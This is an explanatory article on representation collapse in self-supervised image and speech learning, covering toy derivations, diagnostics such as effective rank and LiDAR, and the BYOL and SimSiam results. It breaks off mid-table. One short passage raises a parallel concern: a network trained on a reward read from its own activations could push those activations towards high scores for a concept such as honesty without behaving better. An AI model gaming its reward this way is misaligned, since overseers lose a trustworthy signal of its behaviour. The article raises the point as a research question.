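# Representation collapse when a network learns from targets it generates itself

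## Why a network that predicts its own outputs can succeed by outputting a constant

Representation collapse is a training failure in which a neural network ends up producing the same, or nearly the same, output for every input. The risk is greatest when a network is trained to match its own outputs, because a constant output always matches itself. The network then gets the best possible training score without learning anything about its inputs.

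These methods belong to self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine et al., 2023) describes it as two steps: create a target for each unlabelled image, then train a network in the usual way to predict the target from the image. The target may come from a fixed rule, such as rotating the image and using the angle as the target, or from a network that is itself still learning. Collapse is a risk in the second case.

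An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input, such as a photograph of a bicycle leaning against a brick wall, into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. ResNet-50, a common image encoder, outputs 2,048 numbers. A useful representation keeps what later tasks need, in this case that there is a bicycle and roughly how it stands, and drops the texture of the bricks. To learn such a representation without labels, a researcher makes two altered versions of the photograph, called views, such as a crop around the front wheel and a grey crop around the saddle. Both views show the same bicycle, so their representations should be close. The loss is a single number that measures how far apart they are, such as the squared difference between the two lists. The gradient gives, for each adjustable weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased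 slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many batches of photographs.

Researchers usually judge the trained encoder by linear evaluation, in which they freeze it, train a linear classifier on its representations and report the classifier's accuracy. The standard test is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing scores 0.1 percent.

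### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Hiding part of the photograph and training the network to fill in the missing pixels avoids this problem, because the data fix those pixels in advance. A network that output the same average picture every time would have an error as large as the variance of the pixels, so a constant output is a bad solution.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) and *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) both argue that generating pixels takes a lot of computation and demands detail that a representation may not need. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested the second objection on TinyImagenet, a dataset of small photographs. They ranked the directions in which the pixels vary by how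 much of the variance each explains. A classifier that received only the top directions, which explain 90 percent of the variance, reached 45 percent accuracy, while one that received only the bottom directions, which explain about 20 percent, reached 55 percent. The top directions account for most of the pixel error, and training reduces the error there first, so a network can produce convincing reconstructions long before it has learned what helps with recognition.

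Pixel prediction is still better in some cases. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves both approaches exactly for linear models. Predicting representations works better when the irrelevant features of the input are large, but reconstruction works better when they are small, because it depends less on choosing the views well.

When the target is a representation, though, the network produces both of the things being compared. If f is the encoder and a and b are the two views, the loss is the squared distance between f(a) and f(b). This loss is zero if f outputs the same list c for every input, and no encoder can do better because a squared distance cannot be negative. Many methods add a predictor, a small extra network that maps one view's output to a guess of the other's, but the predictor can also output c. *Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) points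 out the same zero-loss solution in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the representation of one part of an input from another part.

### A one-number example

A perfect score for the constant doesn't yet mean that training will find it. The smallest possible case shows why it tends to.

Let each input be a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the encoder multiply it by a single weight, so that z = wx. Each view adds its own independent noise of variance s. The two outputs are w(x + n₁) and w(x + n₂). Subtract one from the other and x cancels, which leaves w(n₁ − n₂). The variance of n₁ − n₂ is 2s, so the expected squared difference is 2sw², and half of it is the loss:

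L = sw²

The gradient is 2sw. With very small steps, gradient descent follows dw/dt = −2sw, whose solution is w(t) = w(0) exp(−2st). For s = 0.25 the weight falls as exp(−0.5t). Starting from w = 1:

| Time t | Weight w | Loss | Correlation between the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.0017 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.000011 | 0.8 |

The loss falls by a factor of about 22,000, but the correlation in the last column doesn't change. It is 1/(1 + s) whatever the weight is, so the two outputs agree no better, relative to how much they vary, than they did at the start. L depends on the noise but not on the variance of x, which is what the network should encode. The only way to reduce the noise in the output is to shrink the weight, which shrinks the signal from x as well.

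Rescaling every output to length 1 prevents the shrinking, but a real network can still output the same length-1 list for every input. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, ran such a network on ImageNet with its main safeguard removed. The loss quickly reached its minimum, the outputs stopped varying, and linear evaluation accuracy was 0.1 percent. Newer designs can also collapse. In experiments with two recent systems, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, report collapse in half of their runs over ten random seeds. Adding a constraint on the encoder reduced the rate to zero.

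### Total and dimensional collapse

In total collapse, every input gets the same representation. In dimensional collapse, the representations still differ, but they vary along only a few of the available directions, so a list of 128 numbers may hold no more information than a much shorter one.

Extending the one-number example to two numbers shows how partial collapse can come before complete collapse. Suppose the input has two independent components, each with its own weight, and the views add noise of variance 1 to the first component and 0.01 to the second. The first weight falls as exp(−2t) and the second as exp(−0.02t). By t = 5, the first weight is at 0.00005 of its starting value and the second is still at 0.90. For a long stretch of training, the encoder's outputs look varied even though they barely depend on one of the two components.

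Representations can also lose information in ways these two definitions don't cover. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) documents representations that vary a good deal across inputs, and in many directions, but are constant within each hidden category of input. Such representations are useless for a task that depends on differences within a category.

### Early versions of the problem

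Researchers encountered the constant solution about three decades before the current methods. Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton wanted to train neural networks with signals from inside the system instead of an external teacher. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, they trained small network modules on neighbouring patches of a stereo image pair. The patches had only the depth of the surface in common, so training the modules to produce outputs that agreed taught them to represent depth.

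A follow-up paper, *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explains that simply minimising the squared difference between two modules' outputs usually makes both produce the same constant. To get close agreement relative to how much the outputs vary, the paper instead maximises a measure based on the ratio of the variance of the outputs' sum to the variance of their difference. In the one-number example, that ratio is (2 + s)/s at any nonzero w, or 9 for s = 0.25, so shrinking the weight no longer improves the result.

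Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992), in *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, came closer still to today's setup. After the words "Henrietta eats", a listener can predict that some food comes next but not which one. So they had one network classify the next word and a second network predict that classification instead of the word itself. A trivial solution is to put every word in one class, which is perfectly predictable but useless. To discourage this, they added a second loss term that falls when different inputs get different classifications, and balanced it against the prediction error.

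The name "Siamese network", for two copies of a network that share their weights, goes back to work on detecting forged signatures. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) trained such a network on up to 7,701 pairs of signatures. Half the pairs were two genuine signatures from the same person, for which the two outputs were supposed to point the same way (a cosine of 1). The other half paired a genuine signature with a forgery or another person's signature, and their outputs were supposed to point in nearly opposite directions. The labels prevented total collapse because a constant output would have been wrong on every pair in the second half. Something like dimensional collapse still occurred in one version of the network, where the researchers were surprised to find that 38 of the 76 output numbers were redundant.

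### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning provides the same protection against collapse without labels. It trains the network to produce similar outputs for two views of the same photograph (a positive pair) and dissimilar outputs for views of different photographs (a negative pair).

In SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, a batch of N photographs yields 2N views, and each view's partner is the other view of the same photograph. The loss for each view is −log of a fraction whose numerator is exp(similarity to the partner / τ) and whose denominator is the sum of the same expression over all 2N − 1 other views, including the partner. The similarity is the cosine between two outputs, and τ, the temperature, is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the network outputs a constant, every similarity equals 1, the fraction is 1/(2N − 1), and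 the loss is log(2N − 1). At SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 photographs, this is about 9.0, the same loss as picking the partner at random.

*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how this affects training in a linear model, z = Wx, with views made by adding noise. This model extends the one-number example to vectors. The weights now change at a rate set by the spread of the data minus the spread that the views add, each weighted by how similar the outputs are. In the one-number case with s = 0.25, the data term is larger while w is small, so w grows away from zero.

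The subtraction can also give a negative result. Along any direction where the views add more variation than the data contain, the weight still shrinks to zero. Jing and colleagues found a second cause: in networks with several layers, training favours solutions that use few directions, even when the views add little variation. When they trained SimCLR on ImageNet and examined its 128-number outputs, some directions had almost no variation, so contrastive learning still allows dimensional collapse even though it rules out total collapse.

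Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone are enough to tell photographs apart. They suspected that a network could use colour as a shortcut to match crops of the same photograph and learn little else, so they also distorted the crops' colours.

The case for removing negative pairs was mostly practical. Contrastive methods do better with more negatives, and in SimCLR they must all come from the same batch. A batch of 8,192 photographs provides 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. Chen and colleagues used 32 to 128 of Google's TPU chip cores, depending on the batch size. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, could fit at most 1,024 photographs on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Their method, MoCo, avoids this limit by keeping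 a queue of representations from earlier batches to use as negatives. Entries in the queue can only be compared if the encoder that made them hasn't changed much, so MoCo computes them with a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder.

This works but requires more machinery. Grill and colleagues write that the contrastive methods of their day needed large batches, stored banks of representations or special procedures for finding hard negatives, and depended strongly on the choice of views. *IConE* (2026) notes that very small batches provide so few negatives that learning stalls. The principle is also awkward because the loss pushes apart images of the same class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so a batch of 8,192 contains about eight photographs of each. Grill and colleagues therefore asked whether negatives were needed at all, and built BYOL, which uses none even though a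 constant output would satisfy its loss perfectly.

### Other things called collapse

"Neural collapse" and "model collapse" are different phenomena from representation collapse. Neural collapse occurs late in the training of classifiers on labelled data, when the representations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point while the classes stay well apart. Model collapse is the decline in the quality and variety of generative models' outputs when each generation of models trains on data that earlier generations produced.

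### The parallel question about rewards

A similar question arises with a self-read reward, which is computed from the internal activations of the network being trained. A function called a reader turns those activations into a score for some concept, such as honesty. The score may rise because the network's behaviour now fits the concept better, or because the activations have shifted to values that the reader scores highly. Can the training setup prevent the second outcome, as contrastive learning prevents the network from succeeding with a constant output?

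## How to tell whether a representation has collapsed

You can't tell from the training loss whether a network has collapsed. Chen and He's collapsed network reached the lowest possible loss, −1, but a network that had learned to encode everything about each photograph except how it was cropped and recoloured would reach the same loss.

A higher loss can accompany a better representation. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained JEPAs on tabular data. Averaged over one group of settings, the standard design finished with a loss of 0.000 and a test accuracy of 28.2 percent, while a version with a modified predictor had a loss of 0.457 and an accuracy of 43.3 percent.

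The loss also depends on how hard the prediction task is. Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, trained 30 speech models to predict hidden stretches of audio, and varied how much of it they hid. Hiding more raises the loss but makes a model learn more about speech. The loss early in training correlated only weakly with the final word error rate (about −0.3), and models with a higher loss tended to make slightly fewer errors. The loss predicted final performance poorly even though the targets came from a fixed random function, which rules out the constant solution.

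Researchers therefore measure the outputs themselves. The first three checks below need no labels and take minutes.

### Standard deviation of each channel

The first check is to pass a few thousand photographs through the network, rescale each output to length 1, and compute the standard deviation of each of its d numbers, or channels, across the photographs. If the output is the same for every photograph, every standard deviation is zero.

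After rescaling, the squares of an output's d numbers add up to 1. If the outputs spread evenly around zero, the average square in each channel is therefore 1/d and the standard deviation is 1/√d. This is the healthy value, about 0.022 for 2,048 channels. Chen and He measured a standard deviation close to this in their working network and zero in the collapsed one.

They plotted the average over all channels, which can hide channels that have stopped varying. If half the channels are stuck at zero and the other half share the variation equally, the average only falls from 1/√d to 0.71/√d. Looking at each channel separately reveals the stuck channels, but it can't reveal channels that vary while duplicating each other. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) points out this second problem. Suppose that every channel equals +1/√d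 for half the photographs and −1/√d for the other half. Each channel then has exactly the healthy standard deviation, but the whole output takes only two values.

Rescaling also hides shrinking like that in the one-number example. If the loss doesn't rescale the outputs, their raw standard deviation is worth recording too.

### Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

The covariance matrix shows duplicated channels. It is a d-by-d table whose entry for two channels is the average product of their deviations from their means. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the outputs along d perpendicular directions. The first direction has the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the yes-or-no example, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0.

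Researchers plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, usually on a logarithmic scale, and look for a sharp drop. Jing and colleagues found the nearly constant directions in SimCLR's 128-number outputs this way. The number of photographs has to be well above the number of channels. A batch of 256 photographs can produce at most 255 nonzero eigenvalues, so with 2,048 channels at least 1,793 will be zero however good the network is.

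The result also depends on which outputs the researcher measures. Many methods place a small network called a projector between the encoder and the loss, and discard it after training. The 128 numbers came from SimCLR's projector, so dimensional collapse there doesn't mean that the encoder has collapsed to the same extent. The projector seems to protect the encoder. Jing and colleagues report a linear evaluation accuracy of 66.5 percent with a two-layer projector, 61.1 percent with a single linear layer and 51.5 percent with no projector.

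### Effective rank

Effective rank condenses the plot into one number. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. If the matrix holds one output per row, and each channel has mean zero, the squares of its singular values are proportional to the eigenvalues above. Rounding errors make nearly every singular value slightly positive, so the ordinary rank says little about a trained network. Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed a smoother measure in 2007. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

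effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where a value of zero contributes nothing to the sum. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the values, which is largest when they are all equal.

If four normalised singular values are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the outputs vary equally along two directions. Each 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347 to the entropy, the total is 0.693, and the effective rank is exp(0.693) = 2. If the values are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes 0.97 × 0.0305 = 0.030 and each of the others 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046. The total is 0.168, and the effective rank is exp(0.168), or about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 because all four directions have some variation, but nearly all of the variation is along one.

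Li and colleagues use a different summary, which they call AUC. They add up the normalised values from largest to smallest and average the running totals. For values of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the running totals are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.875. With many channels, AUC ranges from about 0.5 to 1, and a higher AUC means more collapse.

| Normalised singular values | Ordinary rank | Effective rank | AUC |
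|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.985 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some code applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead of the singular values. The eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so using them exaggerates the differences. The third row would then have an effective rank of about 1.003. Effective ranks are comparable only if they were computed the same way.

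### Nearest neighbours and linear evaluation

With some labelled photographs, a researcher can test the representation on a task. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training photographs whose representations are closest to that of a test photograph, and predicts their most common label. The classifier needs no training of its own, so a researcher can run it repeatedly while the network trains. Li and colleagues needed about 10 minutes for it on one graphics card, compared with roughly 16 hours for linear evaluation. However, the directions with the most variance dominate the distances, so the classifier can miss information that the encoder has kept in directions with little variance.

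A linear classifier can give those directions more weight, so linear evaluation detects information that the nearest-neighbour check misses. Both methods test only the distinctions in the labels, so a good score on ImageNet's classes is weak evidence about features that other tasks need.

A network can also score badly without collapsing. Chen and He note that chance-level accuracy, 0.1 percent on ImageNet, can mean that training diverged, with the loss growing instead of falling. When they froze the predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5 percent, but the loss stayed high and the network had not collapsed. In another run, they removed batch normalisation from the small networks after the encoder, so each channel was no longer rescaled using the statistics of the batch. Accuracy fell to 34.6 percent, again without collapse. Diagnosing total collapse therefore requires chance-level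 accuracy, a loss at its minimum and standard deviations near zero.

### Partial collapse in small models

Li and colleagues used these checks on SimSiam, Chen and He's method, which compares two views without negative pairs. In linear evaluation on ImageNet, SimSiam reached 68.1 percent with a ResNet-50 encoder, but only 30.0 percent with the smaller ResNet-18 and 16.8 percent with ResNet-34, which is between the two in size.

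They suspected that the encoders were too small for the dataset. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on six subsets of ImageNet, from 1 percent of the photographs to all of them, for 500,000 steps each. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at 5 percent of the data for ResNet-18 and at 10 percent for ResNet-34, and fell with more data. Overfitting doesn't explain the fall, because on the subsets of 10 percent or more the loss was almost the same on training and held-out photographs.

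The ResNet-18 trained on 1 percent of the data had not collapsed at all. When the network was trained on 5 percent or more, about 80 of the 512 singular values fell to zero, and the smallest 300 or so shrank further as the amount of data grew.

Width mattered more than depth. A 50-layer network with 512 output channels and 31.9 million weights reached 17.5 percent, while a 26-layer network with 2,048 channels and half as many weights reached 61.7 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a deep, narrow network can lose information at more layers, which would also explain why ResNet-34 did worse than ResNet-18.

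Linear evaluation accuracy can be predicted without labels by combining AUC with the loss. Across 22 SimSiam models, a linear formula using both explained 95 percent of the variance in accuracy, while AUC alone explained 21 percent and the loss alone explained 6 percent. A low loss may come from learning or from collapse, and AUC helps to separate the two. A network that hasn't collapsed may still have learned little, which can be seen from the loss. This is probably why the ResNet-18 trained on 1 percent of the data did worse than the more collapsed one trained on 5 percent. The formula was fitted to these 22 models, which covered only one method and two encoders, so it may not hold for others.

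Since small subsets had not caused collapse, Li and colleagues tried continual learning, which means training on a stream of data. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on one at a time, discarding each before moving to the next. They also tried a hybrid that switches to ordinary repeated passes over the whole dataset after 40 chunks. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in percent.

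| Schedule | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes over all the data | 30.0 | 16.8 | 68.1 |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5 | 45.0 | 55.9 |
| Chunks first, then repeated passes | 48.3 | 50.3 | 67.6 |

The hybrid restored 18 points for ResNet-18 and more than 33 for ResNet-34. ResNet-50 had not collapsed, and it lost 12 points when trained only on chunks, because it forgot earlier data.

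BYOL uses the same loss as SimSiam but computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the network. It didn't collapse with ResNet-18, and reached 47.6 percent on the ordinary schedule. The slowly updated copy may therefore be essential in a small model even if it looks unnecessary in a large one. Someone who only needs a good small encoder can do better than any of these schedules by training it to copy a larger network's outputs. Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18, using a ResNet-50 trained with SimSiam, and the ResNet-18 reached 58.9 percent.

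### Four kinds of collapse

Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, add two kinds of collapse to total and dimensional collapse. Cluster collapse occurs in methods that learn by assigning each input to one of a fixed set of prototypes, when the network uses only some of them. In intracluster collapse, the representations within a cluster become almost identical, even if the clusters stay well apart. Total collapse is the extreme case of all the others, since representations that are all the same point span no directions, occupy one cluster and don't vary within it.

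The usual remedies differ as well:

- Total collapse: contrastive losses, or devices such as stop-gradients and slowly updated targets.
- Dimensional collapse: whitening, which makes the channels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.
- Cluster collapse: a term in the loss that pushes the network to use all the prototypes evenly.
- Intracluster collapse: training the representation to change with the alteration instead of ignoring it, or reserving part of the representation for style and applying the loss only to the rest.

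Counting how many inputs go to each prototype reveals cluster collapse. Intracluster collapse is easier to overlook, because effective rank can be high while it happens. A thousand clusters, each shrunk to a single point, can still spread across all 512 channels of a ResNet-18. The Graph-JEPA failure described earlier was an intracluster collapse, since the representations were constant within each hidden category. To detect intracluster collapse, a researcher has to measure the variance inside each cluster.

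### How well rank predicts usefulness

A low effective rank is a warning, but a high one is harder to interpret. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using effective rank to choose between training runs without labels. They compute it on the projector's outputs and found 25,600 images enough for an accurate value. They argue that if the representations span R directions, a linear classifier's scores span at most R + 1, counting its constant offset, so too few directions limit how well it can fit many classes. Extra directions remove that limit, but they may contain nothing useful.

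Garrido and colleagues tested this on 110 models from five methods and 11 datasets. When they chose settings such as the learning rate by the highest effective rank, the selected models were on average less than half a point less accurate on ImageNet than those chosen with its labels. Within a method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, but there were exceptions. On a dataset of car images, for example, one method's runs with the highest rank were not the most accurate. They advise comparing rank only between runs of the same method.

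Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *LiDAR* that rank is easy to inflate. Multiplying the outputs by a suitable matrix can change the singular values arbitrarily, and even a random network can have a high effective rank. The effective rank of I-JEPA, a JEPA for images, rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

Their measure, LiDAR, counts only directions that distinguish one photograph from another. It takes several views of each photograph and computes two covariance matrices. B describes how the photographs' average outputs differ from each other. W describes how the views of one photograph differ from that photograph's average, with a small constant added to the diagonal so that W can be inverted. LiDAR is the effective rank formula applied to the eigenvalues of

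W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2)

Each eigenvalue is the ratio of variation between photographs to variation between views of the same photograph. Stretching the outputs along a direction increases both by the same factor, so it barely changes the score. A direction that varies only with the random crop has a ratio near zero and adds almost nothing to the score.

Thilak and colleagues compared the two measures by training many versions of each method with different settings and computing Kendall's τ between each measure and linear evaluation accuracy. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the measure ranks in the same order as accuracy minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. In the table, data2vec is another method that predicts the representations of hidden parts of an input, and VICReg adds a spread term, which penalizes outputs that vary too little or repeat each other.

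| Method | τ for effective rank | τ for LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings drawn at random | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.81 |

Choosing a data2vec model by LiDAR gave 59.4 percent accuracy, close to the best available model's 60.4 percent, while choosing by effective rank gave 48.7 percent. LiDAR's advantage nearly disappeared for I-JEPA with random settings, where effective rank had a τ of 0.90, higher than LiDAR's, when computed on altered views instead of clean photographs. Thilak and colleagues report that LiDAR was sometimes negatively correlated with accuracy for VICReg when they computed it on long projector outputs. LiDAR is also unsuitable for comparing methods because it depends on how each method makes its views.

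Later tests support using rank to compare similar training runs, with some exceptions. In the speech experiment, Whetten and colleagues measured effective rank a quarter of the way through training. Its correlation with the final word error rate was about −0.9, so higher rank went with fewer errors. The relationship disappeared for Basque speech and for recognising speakers, where the finished models performed almost equally well and there was little difference to predict. For English, a brief test with labels was at least as informative as rank, with a correlation of 0.95 or more between early and final error rates.

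De Melo Costa and colleagues compared two ways of improving I-JEPA on ImageNet. Adding a spread term raised its effective rank from 107 to 186, and modifying the predictor raised it to 189. Although these ranks are nearly equal, linear evaluation accuracy was 29.2 percent with the spread term and 31.7 percent with the modified predictor.

Effective rank is much less reliable for comparing different architectures. It can't exceed the number of output channels, so wider models can score higher without being better. *IdEst* (2026) reports that two DINOv3 models, ViT-L and the much larger ViT-7B, have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different effective ranks.

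Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) ran the broadest test, on 260 vision models and six datasets, in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. They measured the encoder's outputs because published models rarely include the projector. The rank correlation between effective rank and the accuracy of a linear classifier ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across datasets. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.56.

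The most reliable measure in their study was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the representations lie. A spiral in three-dimensional space, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1. They estimated it by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Lower values went with higher accuracy, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76 depending on the architecture and the training method. But a network whose representations have stopped varying in most directions will also have a low intrinsic dimension, so the measure is useful for ranking healthy models but can't be relied on to detect collapse.

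## Choosing the target: stop-gradients and slowly updated copies

The checks above reveal a collapse once it has begun. To prevent one, a researcher first has to decide which network supplies the targets. There are four common options:

- The online network, with gradients flowing through both outputs. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction as well as the prediction towards the target.
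- The online network behind a stop-gradient. The target is the same list of numbers, but training treats it as a constant and adjusts the weights only through the prediction.
- A moving average. A second copy of the network computes the targets, and its weights slowly follow those of the online network.
- A fixed random network. The second copy keeps its random starting weights throughout.

A fixed network can't collapse because training never changes it. If the target network in the one-number example has a fixed weight v, half the expected squared difference is smallest when the online weight w equals v/(1 + s). With s = 0.25 and v = 1, w settles at 0.8 instead of falling to zero.

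But a fixed target never improves, and updating it can bring the collapse back. If we copy the weight of 0.8 into the target network and train again, the online weight settles at 0.64. Repeating this lowers it to 0.51, and after 20 rounds it is about 0.01. The two best-known methods without negative pairs, BYOL and SimSiam, therefore combine a changing target with a predictor.

### BYOL

Grill and colleagues started with a fixed ResNet-50 with random weights, which has a linear evaluation accuracy of 1.4 percent on ImageNet. When they trained a second network to predict the first network's outputs for a different view of the same photograph, the second network reached 18.8 percent, probably because it could only predict what the two views had in common. This suggested using the second network as the next target and repeating the process.

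BYOL does this continuously. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Make two views, a and b, of every photograph in the batch.
2. Pass a through the online network. Its projector reduces the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 256, and its predictor turns those into a guess q.
3. Pass b through the target network, which has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. The result is the target z.
4. Rescale q and z to length 1 and compute the loss, ‖q − z‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, z).
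5. Swap the two views, compute the loss again and add it to the first.
6. Take one gradient step on the online weights θ only.
7. Update the target weights ξ by ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

The decay rate τ starts at 0.996, so each step moves the target weights 0.4 percent of the way towards the online weights. At that rate, the target is roughly an average of the online weights over the last 250 steps, which is a little less than one pass over ImageNet at BYOL's batch size of 4,096. τ rises to 1 by the end of training, which freezes the target. Only the online encoder is kept for later use.

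After 1,000 epochs (passes over the dataset), BYOL reached 74.3 percent accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 69.3 percent for SimCLR and 76.5 percent for a comparable network trained on labels. It also depended less on large batches. In shorter runs, cutting the batch from 4,096 photographs to 256 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for BYOL and 3.6 for SimCLR. Leaving out the colour distortions lowered it by 9.1 points for BYOL and 22.2 for SimCLR. The colour shortcut is less of a problem for BYOL because its online network still has to predict whatever else the target encodes.

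Grill and colleagues then varied the target while keeping the predictor. These runs lasted 300 epochs:

| Target | Decay rate τ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random network | 1 | 18.8 |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8 |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5 |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4 |
| Instant copy of the online network | 0 | 0.3 |

The exact decay rate of the moving average matters little between 0.9 and 0.999. A target that never updates gives stable training but a poor representation, and a target that copies the network at every step gives almost chance-level accuracy.

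The figure for the instant copy is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 5.5 percent for an instant copy with a stop-gradient, and 0.3 percent when gradients also flow through the target. In another set of runs with the instant copy, the average was 3.2 percent and the best and worst runs were almost 6 points apart, so the discrepancy with the earlier figure may be due to chance. All of these results are far below 72.5 percent, and they made the moving average look essential.

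### SimSiam

Chen and He found that it wasn't. SimSiam uses one encoder f, which here includes the projector, and one predictor h. It has no second set of weights:

```
for each batch of photographs:
    a, b   = two random views of each photograph
    za, zb = f(a), f(b)
    qa, qb = h(za), h(zb)
    loss   = -cos(qa, constant(zb)) / 2 - cos(qb, constant(za)) / 2
    take one gradient step on f and h
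```

The word "constant" marks the stop-gradient. In the first half of the loss, the encoder receives a gradient through view a but not through view b, and in the second half the roles are swapped. Each view therefore trains the encoder only in the half where it is not the target.

After 100 epochs on ImageNet, SimSiam reached 67.7 percent accuracy. Without the stop-gradient and with everything else unchanged, it reached 0.1 percent, the total collapse described earlier. Both runs used the predictor, batch normalisation and rescaling to length 1, so those three together aren't enough to prevent collapse.

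SimSiam also worked with an ordinary optimiser and small batches. Accuracy was 66.1 percent with 64 photographs per batch and 68.1 percent with 256. Using only one half of the loss lowered accuracy but didn't cause collapse.

### Why the two papers seemed to disagree

Grill and colleagues reported near-total failure without the moving average, but Chen and He removed it and still got a good encoder. These results were confusing partly because a moving-average target always comes with a stop-gradient, since gradient descent doesn't update the target's weights. An experiment that replaces the target network with the online network and lets gradients through removes both safeguards at once.

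A later version of the BYOL paper resolved most of the disagreement. Grill and colleagues suspected that the moving average helps by changing the targets slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. If so, a predictor that learned faster should make the moving average unnecessary. To test this, they went back to the instant copy and raised only the predictor's learning rate. Doubling it gave 62.8 percent accuracy, and multiplying it by ten gave about 66.5 percent. Chen and He, who were working on SimSiam at the same time, note the result in their paper.

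The moving average isn't necessary for avoiding collapse, but it usually improves accuracy. BYOL with a moving average was still 6 points more accurate than BYOL with the faster predictor but no moving average. In Chen and He's own comparison, SimSiam reached 68.1 percent after 100 epochs to BYOL's 66.5, but 71.3 percent after 800 epochs to BYOL's 74.3. A moving average helps even when negative pairs already rule out total collapse. Adding one to SimCLR raised accuracy from 69.4 to 70.7 percent, while adding only a stop-gradient gave 69.2.

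The ResNet-18 results of Li and colleagues suggest that the moving average matters more in small encoders. But it can't prevent collapse in every setup. BYOL without its predictor reached only 0.2 percent accuracy. In the linear model of De Melo Costa and colleagues, the speed of the average affects how quickly a network near the collapsed state moves towards or away from it, but not the direction.

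It is still unclear why SimSiam needed no special treatment of its predictor, which had the same learning rate as the encoder in the 67.7 percent run. The two methods also differ in their optimisers, where they apply batch normalisation and the shape of the predictor, and any of these could be responsible.

### The dispute over batch normalisation

Another explanation was that BYOL implicitly compared different photographs through batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. The output for one photograph therefore depends on the others in the batch.

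The idea came from a failed reproduction, described in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020). Researchers at this AI company had left batch normalisation out of the projector and predictor by mistake, and their network learned nothing. They then compared several versions, training a ResNet-18 for ten epochs on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs:

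| Normalisation in the two small networks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in both | 57.7 |
| Batch normalisation in the projector only | 55.3 |
| Batch normalisation in the predictor only | 48.0 |
| Layer normalisation in both | 29.4 |
| None | 28.3 |
| Random baseline | 28.8 |

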